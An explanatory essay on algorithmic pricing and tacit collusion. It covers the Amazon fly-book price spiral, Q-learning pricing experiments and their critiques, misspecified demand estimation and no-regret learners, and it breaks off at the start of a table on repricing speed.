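# Firms' goals and the market outcomes that no human chose

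## How one firm's goal differs from the market's result

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set or recommend prices that a person would otherwise decide one by one. Hotels and airlines have done this for decades, and online marketplaces spread it to ordinary retail. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) describes how the software usually works. The software combines data on prices, sales, stock and customers' responsiveness, estimates how different prices would affect a business goal such as revenue, profit or market share, allows for competitors' likely responses, and applies the best price. Similar programs bid for advertising space and trade securities. In each case, people at a firm supply an objective and some limits, such as "maximize profit, but never sell below cost". That instruction is the firm-level goal. The market outcome, by contrast,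 is the prices, allocations and profits that all the firms' decisions produce together.

Much of the public argument about pricing in 2026 concerns how a single retailer treats its own customers. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, report that legislators in at least 30 American states have considered pricing bills during the year, and that many shoppers suspect stores of charging different people different amounts. Walmart's chief executive replied in a blog post, "We price the product, not the person." But a retailer can keep that promise and still charge a price that nobody there intended, because its prices also depend on what rivals' software does.

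### Two sellers of a book about flies

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes a case that shows the difference between each firm's goal and the market's result unusually well, because an outsider worked out both sellers' pricing rules. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91.

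Eisen watched the page for the following days and found a pattern. Once a day a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

or an increase of about 27 percent a day. Suppose bordeebook starts at $100. After one round its price is $126.84. After ten rounds it is about $1,080, after 39 it has passed $1 million, and after 52 it stands at about $23.4 million. That is seven and a half weeks at a round a day. The real listing peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, which is again about 1.27 times as much.

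Each rule was reasonable on its own. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin over the going price. Against a rival whose price stays at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and bordeebook's gives $127.06. But when each seller set its price from the other's, the result depended on the product of the two multipliers, so neither could tell from its own multiplier whether prices would rise or fall. With profnath's at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17 percent makes prices grow without end, and any smaller markup makes them shrink.

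This is a small example, with crude pricing rules and a single slow-selling book. A maximum price in either program would have prevented the absurd prices, but the programs would still have interacted. If bordeebook's program had capped its price at $500, both prices would have climbed to about $500 and stayed there without attracting attention online. The prices that matter to buyers are like these, high but still low enough that people pay them. To recognize such a price, an observer needs to know what it would have been without the interaction.

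### What counts as a high price

Economists usually answer with a model market simple enough to solve exactly. The version that most experiments on pricing software now share comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In its basic form two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each product costs 1 to make and has a quality of 2, in the same units as the price. In every round both firms set prices at the same moment, and each potential buyer takes one product, the other, or neither. The demand formula is of a type that economists call logit. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two prices, and let

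A = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and B = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25).

Firm 1 then sells to A ÷ (A + B + 1) of the potential buyers, and firm 2 sells to B ÷ (A + B + 1). The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The number 0.25 measures how different the products seem to buyers. The closer it is to zero, the more buyers switch for a small saving. A firm's profit is its price minus 1, multiplied by its share of potential buyers.

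The competitive price is the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In this market, a firm does best, given its rival's price, when its margin over cost equals 0.25 ÷ (1 − its own share). When both firms meet this condition, the price is about 1.47, each sells to 47 percent of buyers, and each earns 0.223. The competitive price is well above the cost of 1 because a firm with a somewhat distinctive product can always charge more than cost.

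The monopoly price maximizes the two firms' joint profit. Someone who owned both firms would lose nothing when a customer switched between them, so the profit-maximizing margin becomes 0.25 ÷ (1 − the firms' combined share). This gives a price of about 1.93 and a profit of 0.337 for each firm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) gives the two benchmarks as 1.473 and 1.925. At the monopoly price, those who still buy pay more, and the share who go without rises from about 6 percent to 27 percent.

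A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever the cause, so the term does not imply wrongdoing.

Why wouldn't two firms that each want profit simply charge 1.93? The table shows what each earns at several pairs of prices. Its last column is a summary measure, explained below.

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
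| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 1.60 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 1.93 | 1.47 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |

If firm 1 cuts its price to 1.60 while its rival stays near 1.93, firm 1's profit rises from 0.34 to 0.41 and the rival's falls by half, to 0.17. (The most profitable cut, to about 1.66, earns only slightly more.) The rival then has a reason to cut its price too. If the firms take turns choosing the most profitable price against the other's last one, prices fall from 1.93 to 1.66, 1.55, 1.51 and 1.49, and settle at 1.47. Both firms pursue profit at every step, but each ends up with a third less than it started with. This too is a market outcome that no firm chose, and here buyers gain.

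The temptation to undercut is stronger with more firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses the same market with four sellers, where the competitive price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three hold at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and lowers each rival's profit to 0.08.

Now suppose the two firms set prices repeatedly, and each expects that a single cut will send both back to the competitive price for good. The best cut then brings an extra 0.07 once and costs 0.11 in every later round. Holding the price at 1.93 is worthwhile for any firm that values next round's profit at more than about 40 percent of this round's, a threshold that Calvano and colleagues also report. Most firms value the next day's profit far more highly than that. This arrangement, in which firms keep prices high without any agreement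 because each expects a price cut to bring punishment, is called tacit collusion. People have managed it without computers, and learning programs can arrive at it by trial and error, with no instruction to do so.

Tacit collusion is thus one of several causes of supracompetitive prices. Calvano and colleagues insist that a high price alone does not prove collusion, since it may equally come from software that has failed to find a better price. The fly book, for example, was priced at some two hundred thousand times any sensible level, but no threat of punishment kept the price there. Either seller could have gained at once by charging $100.

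### Measuring how far prices have moved

To compare experiments, researchers convert profits to a common scale. The collusion index, which Calvano and colleagues write as the Greek letter Δ, is

Δ = (average profit per firm − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. If both firms charge 1.60, it is (0.272 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223), or 0.43, so the firms capture 43 percent of what they could gain by acting as one.

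Despite its name, the index measures only how much the firms earn, not why, because its formula has no term for punishment, expectation or intent. In the third row of the table, one firm is undercutting the other, which is the opposite of collusion, yet the index is 0.58 because it averages the firms' very unequal profits. The index also measures profit rather than price. A price of 1.60 is only 28 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but it brings profits 43 percent of the way. Prices can also be too high for the firms' own good. If both firms charge 2.35, they lose so many buyers that each earns what it would have earned at 1.47, and the index returns to 0. At higher prices the index is negative, which is why Lee also reports a second index based on prices. If both firms in this market set a price as extreme as the fly book's, they would sell nothing and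 the index would be about −1.9. Both firms and buyers would be worse off than under the fiercest price competition in the table.

The index is harder to calculate for real markets because it requires the competitive and monopoly profits. In a simulation, the experimenter can compute both from the demand formula, but investigators don't have that formula for groceries or apartments. Field studies have to estimate the competitive price indirectly, for example by comparing places or periods with and without pricing software, so their results are rougher.

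### Unchosen prices are older than software

A price that nobody chose is not in itself a sign that something has gone wrong. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in the eighteenth century that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He was thinking more of governments and laws than of prices. The economist Friedrich Hayek took up the observation, and Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson* traces Hayek's idea of "spontaneous order" to it.

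*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic argument for leaving prices undesigned. If one source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Users of tin all over the world then economize and turn to substitutes, which raises the prices of the substitutes too. Hardly any of these users know what happened, or need to. The knowledge needed to use tin well is scattered among thousands of people, in a form that no central office could collect, and the price conveys the little that each of them needs. Hayek regrets that people undervalue this mechanism because it is "not the product of human design". He replies to those who want "conscious direction" that the problem is how to use more knowledge than any one mind can control.

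If that is right, "no human decided this price" is not a valid complaint, because no human decides the price in Hayek's imagined tin market either. The remaining question is whether it matters that firms now delegate the decision to software, and Hayek's own argument is a place to start looking for the answer.

Delegating pricing to software can strengthen or weaken Hayek's mechanism, depending on how heavily the software weighs rivals' prices against everything else. The tin price is useful because each buyer and seller brings some knowledge of particular circumstances to it. The two rules for the fly book used only the other seller's price, so news about readers, stocks or printing costs could not affect the result. After a few weeks, the price reflected only the two multipliers. Most commercial pricing software uses much more information. According to the OECD, it draws on stock levels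 and customers' responses, which are the kind of local detail Hayek cared about. Such software may well adjust prices to circumstances faster than a manager could.

Hayek was also defending competition, which he described as planning divided among many separate people. He disliked planning by an organized industry, which he called monopoly and described as a halfway house that few people like once they see it. If separate programs settle near the monopoly price, many firms still decide for themselves, as he wanted, but they charge close to what a monopoly would. His essay gives no way to judge such a case, so it would be a mistake to cite it for either side.

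Software can also change a price when no person is present. A bookseller who had to type in $2 million by hand would have stopped, whatever rule of thumb had led to the figure. With software, a person uses judgment earlier, when writing the goal and limits, and often before knowing what rivals will do. But a written rule has an advantage over a manager's habits because people can read it. Eisen could predict both sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, which nobody could have done for two human booksellers.

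### Three senses of control

People disagree about whether firms have lost control when they get a price that none of them chose, partly because "control" can mean several things. These include foresight, the ability to predict the market outcome; direction, the ability to steer it by changing one's own goal; and correction, the ability to stop or reverse it once it has happened. People may have any of these without the others.

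Foreseeing the fly book's price climb required knowing both multipliers, and each seller presumably knew only its own. Eisen, who owned neither program, could foresee more than either seller. Either seller could have stopped the climb by changing its own multiplier, but bordeebook would have had to give up nearly all its markup, and profnath would have had to undercut its rival by more than 21 percent instead of 0.17 percent. Correction was simple. One seller's price went back to $106.23, and the other seller's rule lowered its price within the day, though by then the listing had been absurd for weeks.

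In the two-firm market, a firm at the competitive price cannot raise the market's prices alone. If it goes from 1.47 to 1.93 while its rival stays at 1.47, its profit falls from 0.22 to 0.12 and its rival's rises to 0.37. At the monopoly price, either firm can bring prices down by cutting its own, but a manager whose goal is long-run profit has good reason not to. Buyers and regulators would like lower prices but do not set them.

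Outsiders also have to notice a problem before they can correct it. A biologist shopping for a textbook noticed a price of $1.7 million at a glance, but a price of 1.60 looks ordinary even where competition would have led to 1.47. Calvano and colleagues observe that collusion is notoriously hard to detect from market outcomes, and that firms seldom disclose the details of the software they use.

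## How learning programs arrive at high prices

The two sellers of the fly book used fixed rules, so anyone who knew both multipliers could work out the next price. People give a newer kind of pricing program a goal instead of a rule. The program tries different prices, records the profits and shifts toward the prices that earn more over time. Computer scientists call this trial-and-error method reinforcement learning. When two such programs compete, each one's trials change the market in which the other is learning, and nobody can work out the eventual price from either program's instructions.

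### Q-learning, step by step

Most experiments use Q-learning, a method from 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each state (a situation it may face) and a column for each action it can take. In Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market, described in the previous section, the state is the pair of prices that the firms charged in the last round. The action is the firm's next price, and the reward is the profit it then earns. The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price, so each table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

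Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the total profit the firm will earn if it charges that price in that situation and then keeps choosing the prices that look best. In this total, the program gives each round's profit 95 percent of the weight of the previous round's. If two firms both charge 1.78 forever, each earns about 0.322 per round, for a weighted total of 0.322 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or about 6.4.

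A round has four steps:

1. The program finds the row for the last round's prices.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest value in that row, and sometimes picks a price at random.
3. Both firms' prices take effect, which determines the firm's profit and the next state.
4. The program updates the single cell it has just used.

The update formula is

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × highest value in the next row).

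The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and Calvano and colleagues mostly set it to 0.15. The discount factor δ is the 0.95 mentioned above.

Suppose both firms last charged 1.78, and one program now tries 1.62 while its rival stays put. Its profit for the round is 0.354, more than the 0.322 it would have earned at 1.78. But suppose the rival has tended to answer such cuts with low prices of its own, so that the highest value in the next row is only 6.10. If the old value of the cell was 6.40, the new one is

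0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.10) = 6.36.

The estimate falls even though the price cut raised profit immediately. After enough trials like this one, the program stops cutting its price from 1.78. This behavior results from the weight on future profit and the rival's past behavior, since no programmer wrote a rule against undercutting.

The program explores through the random choices in step 2. At first it picks every price at random, and the chance of a random pick then shrinks by the same proportion each round. In the main experiment, the chance is still 67 percent after 100,000 rounds and falls below 2 percent after a million. Under certain conditions, a single Q-learner will find the best policy if its environment stays the same. Nobody has proved this for two Q-learners that learn at once, because each one's environment keeps changing as the other learns.

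### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The programs received data on past prices and their own profits, could not communicate, and started with no information about demand. A session ended when, for both programs, the price estimated to be best in each of the 225 states had not changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average.

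The collusion index was 0.85 in the main experiment, and between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration. It was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Part of that decline may reflect poorer learning, since each program's table grows to about 50,000 cells with three firms and over 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When the researchers let three programs explore more, the index rose to about 0.75. With two firms, the index was still 0.71 when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's. The largest obstacle to collusion they found was a competitor that entered and left the market at random, which lowered the index to below 0.60.

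To rule out bad learning as the cause, the researchers also tried removing the conditions for tacit collusion. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, too low for the threat of punishment to hold the monopoly price, the index dropped to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also ended up near the competitive price. (The coarse price grid can account for an index of up to 0.12 by itself.)

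Calvano and colleagues' best-known test starts after the programs have finished learning. The experimenters overrode one program for a single round and made it charge the price that would earn the most against its rival's current price. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the firm that cut first ended up worse off overall. The researchers concluded that their programs had learned tacit collusion.

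The researchers also raised two doubts about how widely the result applies. The first is the time learning takes, since a shop that changed its price every hour would need 97 years to get through 850,000 rounds. The second is that each program had adapted to one particular partner. When they paired each trained program with one it had not trained with, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

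### Faster programs

Frick (2026) addresses the first doubt in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* by replacing the table with soft actor-critic, a method that uses two neural networks. The critic network estimates the value of any price in any situation, and the actor network turns those estimates into a range of prices to draw from. Because the networks are continuous functions, trying a price of 1.62 also shifts the estimates for neighboring prices such as 1.61, about which a Q-learner would learn nothing. The method also explores more where its estimates are poor and less where one price is clearly better.

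Frick ran 100 simulations of the same two-firm market for 50,000 rounds each, or a little under six years if prices are set hourly. The collusion index ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.30. This average is much lower than Q-learning's 0.85 and also below the 0.40 that Frick gives as a benchmark for uniform pricing. He then forced each program in turn to cut its price for one round. In 36 percent of these tests, the cut was not profitable. When it was, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

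The 36 percent figure does not by itself show that the programs had learned to punish, because the share was already 41 percent after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level. The price changes in the cases that passed are better evidence. Prices dropped for a round after the forced cut and then rose again step by step, as long as both programs raised them together. With three firms, the average index was about 0.25, and the programs reached this kind of mutual best response in 30 percent of sessions.

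Frick mentions in passing a different algorithm, proximal policy optimization, that reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds. It charged high prices whatever its rival did and never punished it, so any competitor free to undercut it would have profited. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a similar result from an experiment by Hettich, in which a faster deep-learning version of Q-learning exploited the ordinary version instead of colluding with it.

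### Punishment or error

Since shortly after the founding experiment, researchers have disagreed about whether Q-learning produces tacit collusion or only a mistake that benefits both firms by accident. If it is a mistake, a price cut would be profitable, but neither program has learned this.

High prices may be an error caused by too little exploration. A Q-learner revises its estimate of what a price will earn only when it charges that price. If it tries a lower price while its rival happens to be charging very little, it earns a poor profit and its estimate for that price falls. Once random exploration has faded, it may never try that price again, so the estimate stays low. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin traced high prices to insufficient exploration. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested the idea with programs that considered only the current round's profit. When these programs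 updated their estimates for every price after each round, including prices they had not charged, the market settled at the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, a reply by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, argues that the programs in that study explored mechanically, and that programs exploring at random do learn genuine collusion.

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel challenged the forced price cut as a test. They showed that prices can drop and then recover under pairs of strategies that are neither best responses to each other nor punishment schemes. A conclusive test would have to check every way of departing from the usual prices. They did this for a market with two possible prices, but with 15 there are too many strategies to list.

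Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, avoided the listing. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. On average, the pairs' final prices were 67 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Two firms charging that price would score about 0.87 on the profit-based collusion index, so the replication agrees well with the original. The forced price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, which also agrees well with the original.

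Then they forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival reacted much as it had to a cut, dropping its price from 1.78 to about 1.51 before both programs returned to their earlier prices. Human cartels are not known to punish members for raising prices, though they acknowledge that a strategy of punishing any departure would still be logically possible. They also traced where prices went from each of the 225 states. In 89 percent of pairs, every state led back to the same long-run prices, so prices would recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported almost the same result for 92 percent of their sessions and taken it as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. But tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time, although they took 14 rounds on average, compared with five for trained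 pairs.

The most damaging result is that the best possible plan against one program's fixed table earned 17.5 percent more on average than carrying on as before. The plans considered included ones that cut the price, wait for the response and cut again. In five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained using Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the gain was still 10.4 percent. The original paper had reported that both programs were playing best responses in about half of sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two findings are compatible, because they read the earlier check as covering only improvements made one step at a time.

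No real seller could compute that plan without a copy of its rival's table. Some of the original evidence still suggests that the programs punish price cuts. After a small forced cut, both programs went below the cut price before recovering, which would be odd if they were merely drifting back to their usual prices. Profits were also higher in settings where the programs responded more sharply to a cut. The programs' responses seem to deter a brief price cut, which is probably what a curious manager would try first, but not a longer and better-informed campaign.

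In both papers, high prices depended on the two programs having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together and switched off learning, prices fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way to the monopoly price. The lower figure is again about 0.2 in profit terms. They also found that coordination weakens when programs have more prices to choose from. With 100 possible prices and the same amount of training, prices rose only 24 percent of the way to the monopoly price, or roughly 0.37 in profit terms. Calvano and colleagues had found 0.70 with 100 prices, but they let their programs run until they stabilized.

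Programs can settle on high prices even with no memory of past prices. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza call the mechanism spontaneous coupling. Suppose two programs can charge only 1.93 or 1.60, with the profits given in the previous section's table. In any single round, 1.60 earns more whichever price the rival charges. It earns 0.41 rather than 0.34 if the rival charges 1.93, and 0.27 rather than 0.17 if the rival charges 1.60. Each program keeps a running estimate of the profit from each price. While both charge 1.60, their estimates for that price fall toward 0.27. If their old estimates for 1.93 are higher than that, both switch to 1.93 at about the same time and earn 0.34. If one later tries 1.60 again, it earns more for a few rounds until the other also cuts its price, and the cycle restarts. Each program compares what the two prices earned at different times, and never learns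 what they would have earned against the same rival price. The effect depends on slow learning, and other ways of setting the learning rate can make it disappear.

### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) doubt that many firms use Q-learning, since it is complex and costly to train. They describe a simpler and more common method. A firm fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales, charges the price that maximizes estimated profit, adds the result to its records and repeats. Many such firms leave competitors' prices out of the curve because they cannot see them or want a simpler model. Statisticians call such a model misspecified because it omits something relevant.

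One of the authors' cases has numbers simple enough to follow by hand. Two firms have no costs, and each one's sales are

1 − own price + 0.5 × rival's price.

The competitive price is 2/3, where each firm earns 0.444. The monopoly price is 1, where each earns 0.5.

Suppose both firms charged 0.70 last month and 0.90 this month. Each sold 0.65 and then 0.55. A firm that looks only at its own records sees that raising the price by 0.20 cost it 0.10 in sales, and fits the line

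sales = 1 − 0.5 × own price.

The most profitable price on that line is 1.00, with predicted sales of 0.50. Both firms charge 1.00 and each sells exactly 0.50, so neither has any reason to doubt the model. But the model is badly wrong about what a price cut would do. If one firm cut its price to 0.75 while its rival stayed at 1.00, the model predicts that its profit would fall from 0.50 to 0.469. Its profit would actually rise by an eighth, to 0.563.

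The error arises because the two prices moved together. When a firm raised its price, its rival did too, which kept customers from leaving, and the firm attributed their loyalty to its own product. If the rival had stayed at 0.80 in both months, the firm would have sold 0.70 and then 0.50. It would have found the true slope of −1 and charged 0.70, the best reply to 0.80.

Let *r* be how much the rival's price has typically moved when the firm's own price moved by 1 (formally, the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the firm's own price). The fitted slope is then −1 + 0.5*r*. If *r* is the same for both firms and stays constant, their prices settle at 1 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5*r*).

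| *r* | Fitted slope | Price where both settle | Best price against that rival | Profit missed by not switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | none |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 12.5% |

Prices can move together even if nobody coordinates them. Baek and colleagues start their firms with a phase of independent random pricing, so *r* is close to zero. If both firms happen to experiment around 0.50, each one estimates that it should charge more, so both raise their prices during the same weeks. With those weeks in their records, both firms underestimate how sensitive customers are to price, and their next estimates of the best price are higher still. Baek and colleagues prove that this process sustains itself. When both firms experiment around the same average and the experiments are very small, prices end at the monopoly level if that average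 was below the competitive price or above the monopoly price. If it was in between, prices stay where they started.

The proof assumes long histories and a linear demand curve, but the paper's simulations relax both. When experimental prices averaged 0.66, slightly below the competitive price, about a quarter of runs stayed near the competitive price and the rest ended close to the monopoly price. Another simulation covered 801 apartments, using demand estimates for Boston. The median rent ended above the competitive benchmark for most starting points, and rents were already elevated after five rounds of repricing. Because the benchmark was the city's observed rents, the simulation shows what the method could do in such a market but does not measure what Boston's landlords have done.

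Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers much like those of Baek and colleagues, except that theirs can go on experimenting, and reach a more reassuring conclusion. They call a seller oblivious if its demand model ignores rivals and informed if the model includes them. A firm's own random price changes are unrelated to its rival's, so they increase the variance of its prices but not their covariance with the rival's prices, and *r* shrinks. If half of the variation in each firm's price comes from independent experiments and half from movements the firms share, *r* is 0.5 and the price in the example is 0.80. If experiments of a constant size never stop, prices converge to the competitive level. If the experiments fade away, prices can settle almost anywhere from competitive to near-monopoly levels, depending on chance.

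Permanent experiments cost money because each one moves the price away from the seller's best estimate, a loss Wu and Zeevi call an exploration tax. Informed sellers can experiment less and less and still learn the true demand, and in a mixed market they earn more than oblivious ones. Including rivals' prices is therefore each seller's best choice whatever the others do, and when they all do so the market becomes competitive. A firm that left rivals' prices out of its model in the hope of higher prices would be relying on its competitors to do the same.

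### Regret, and programs that provably compete

Mathematicians have proved that some learning programs end up at competitive prices. The proofs rely on regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned under a specified alternative to what it did. The choice of alternative matters a great deal.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing, and each can charge $1, $2 or $3. Each day 100 buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge $3 on the same half of the days and $1 on the rest, each earns $150 on the $3 days and $50 on the $1 days, an average of $100 a day.

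*Best-in-hindsight regret* (also called external regret) compares this record with using one price throughout. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it as

(total profit of the best single price − total profit earned) ÷ number of rounds.

Charging $2 every day would have brought in $200 on the high-price days and nothing on the low-price days, which again averages $100. Either of the other prices would have averaged $75, so the seller has no regret in this sense.

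*Swap regret* allows a subtler alternative, in which the seller replaces each price it used with another of its choice. The rule "charge $2 whenever I charged $3" would have brought in $200 on the $3 days and changed nothing on the others, for an average of $125. The swap regret is therefore $25 a day. Internal regret, a related measure, considers one such replacement at a time. Wu and Zeevi use a stricter standard than either, comparing the seller's profit in each round with the most it could have earned given its rivals' prices in that round.

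A no-regret program is one whose average regret shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever its rivals do. A standard example, exponential weights (or multiplicative weights), picks prices at random but steadily raises the odds of those that would have earned more. Hartline bounds its best-in-hindsight regret at 2√(ln *k* ÷ *n*) times the largest possible profit, for *k* prices and *n* rounds. With 15 prices and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 3 percent of that profit. In this basic form, the seller must work out after each round what every other price would have earned.

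Pricing programs can have no best-in-hindsight regret and still reach high prices. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove this in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* by constructing such programs for a two-firm logit market where customers must buy from one of the firms. The programs can reach prices as high as one likes. The pattern of $3 days and $1 days gives a sense of how this can happen, since no single price would have earned more than the pattern did, although an obvious adjustment would have.

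A weaker-sounding property, avoiding dominated prices, is enough. A price is dominated if some other price would have earned more in nearly every round so far. A program is domination-avoiding if it eventually almost never charges a dominated price. Nisan and Zerah show that when every firm uses such a program, abandoning some prices makes others dominated, so the programs abandon those too. In Calvano and colleagues' market, no firm can charge more than 1.97. Against any rival price up to 1.97, charging 1.68 earns more than charging anything higher, so both programs abandon the prices above 1.68. For the same reason, they then abandon prices above 1.56, then above 1.51, then above 1.49. They also abandon the lowest prices in a similar sequence, leaving only prices close to 1.47.

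The formal result covers two identical firms with logit demand and a fixed list of prices that spans the competitive one. In the long run, both firms charge within two steps of the competitive price in almost every round, though the theorem does not bound how long this takes. It applies to many programs, including multiplicative weights and every program that eliminates internal or swap regret. Hartline describes a method for converting any program with no best-in-hindsight regret into one with no swap regret, which a firm could use to get this guarantee.

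Q-learning is not domination-avoiding, because it counts future profit. It can keep charging 1.78 when 1.62 would have earned more in every round, because it estimates that cutting its price would lower profit in later rounds. Its memory of past prices does not disqualify it, because Nisan and Zerah prove that a domination-avoiding program remains one if it runs a separate copy of itself for each of a limited number of situations, such as each pair of past prices. The estimate-then-optimize sellers also fall outside the theorem, but for a different reason. At a price of 1.00, they pass up a price that would earn more in every round because their estimated demand curve does not show that it is better.

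The theorem also requires *both* firms to use a qualifying program. Baek and colleagues cite work by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and coauthors showing that if one firm commits to a no-regret program and its rival optimizes against it, prices rise above the competitive level. In the linear market from the worked example, a rival that knows the program will learn the best reply to any steady price does best by charging 0.71, and the program then learns to charge 0.68. Both prices are slightly above 2/3, and both firms earn slightly more than they would at 2/3. Hartline notes that a rival facing a no-swap-regret program can gain as much as it would by committing publicly to a price, but no more. Programs that guarantee only low best-in-hindsight regret can lose more to a clever opponent.

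### What the choice of program leaves to managers

A manager who installs a patient learner such as Q-learning sets the weight it puts on future profit, which helps determine whether prices rise. Lowering that weight would make the market more competitive, but the manager has no more reason to do that than to cut prices by hand. The manager also can't predict where prices will settle, because that depends on the rival's program and the history the two programs share. Retraining or replacing the program would probably disrupt high prices, at least until the new pair had learned to coordinate. Den Boer and his coauthors add that a Q-learner may be a poor choice if a rival can exploit it while it is still learning.

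When high prices come from poor exploration or a misspecified demand curve, the firm's interest and its customers' interest partly coincide, because the firm could earn more by charging less. It can correct the mistake through ordinary technical work, by trying neglected prices again or adding competitors' prices to the model. The first firm to do this gains at its rivals' expense. Prices then fall, and if every firm follows, they may all earn less than they did with the mistake. An executive who understood that might leave the model alone, and the high price would then be partly intended.

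Managers have the most foresight when they choose a no-swap-regret program, because they know roughly where prices will end up if their competitors choose one too. But they also give up any extra profit a patient program might have made by keeping prices high. An instruction to maximize profit doesn't require them to make that trade.

Most managers will not know which of these situations they are in. Their sales may match the forecasts exactly, as they did in the worked example at the monopoly price. A manager can find out by charging less for a while and watching how competitors respond. A single round is too short, because Q-learners' prices dip and recover after almost any disturbance. The cut has to last long enough to show whether it is profitable once rivals have responded, and somebody at the firm has to override the program during that time.

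## Automated repricing in fuel and online retail

Pricing software can raise prices without learning anything, as the fly book showed, and fixed rules are still common. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg 2025) found that in the Swedish fuel market between 2021 and 2023, three of the four major chains used rule-based programs from outside suppliers, and only a handful of stations used AI. Rule-based programs can change prices far more often than a person would, and they apply their rule every time a rival changes its price. Both features affect how profitable it is to compete hard.

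### Speed as commitment

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, analyze two sellers that are identical except that one can change its price more often. In their worked example neither has any costs, and each one's sales are

1 − own price + rival's price.

If a rival's price is fixed, a seller earns the most by charging half of (1 + the rival's price). If both sellers set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1, so the competitive price is 1. At the monopoly price of 1.50, each would earn 1.50.

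Suppose that seller S sets its price every Sunday, while seller F's software checks S's price every hour. S cannot change its price again until the next Sunday, so F's most profitable rule is the one just given, and S can work out what F will charge in response to any price. If S posts 1.50, F charges 1.25, and S sells 0.75 units and earns 1.125.

The next Sunday, S considers cutting its price from 1.50 to 1.125, its best reply to F's price of 1.25. If F's price didn't change, S's profit would rise to 1.27. But F's software would cut F's price to 1.06 within the hour. S would then sell 0.94 units instead of 1.125, and its profit for the week would be 1.05, less than it earns now. S does best by staying at 1.50.

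F's software is not punishing S, as the learning programs in the previous section appeared to do. A price of 1.06 is simply F's most profitable answer to 1.125. The software matters because S can be sure the answer will come before many customers have bought. The longer F takes to respond, the more S gains from a cut, and the lower both prices are:

| When F can respond | S's price | F's price | S's profit | F's profit | Collusion index |
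|---|---|---|---|---|---|
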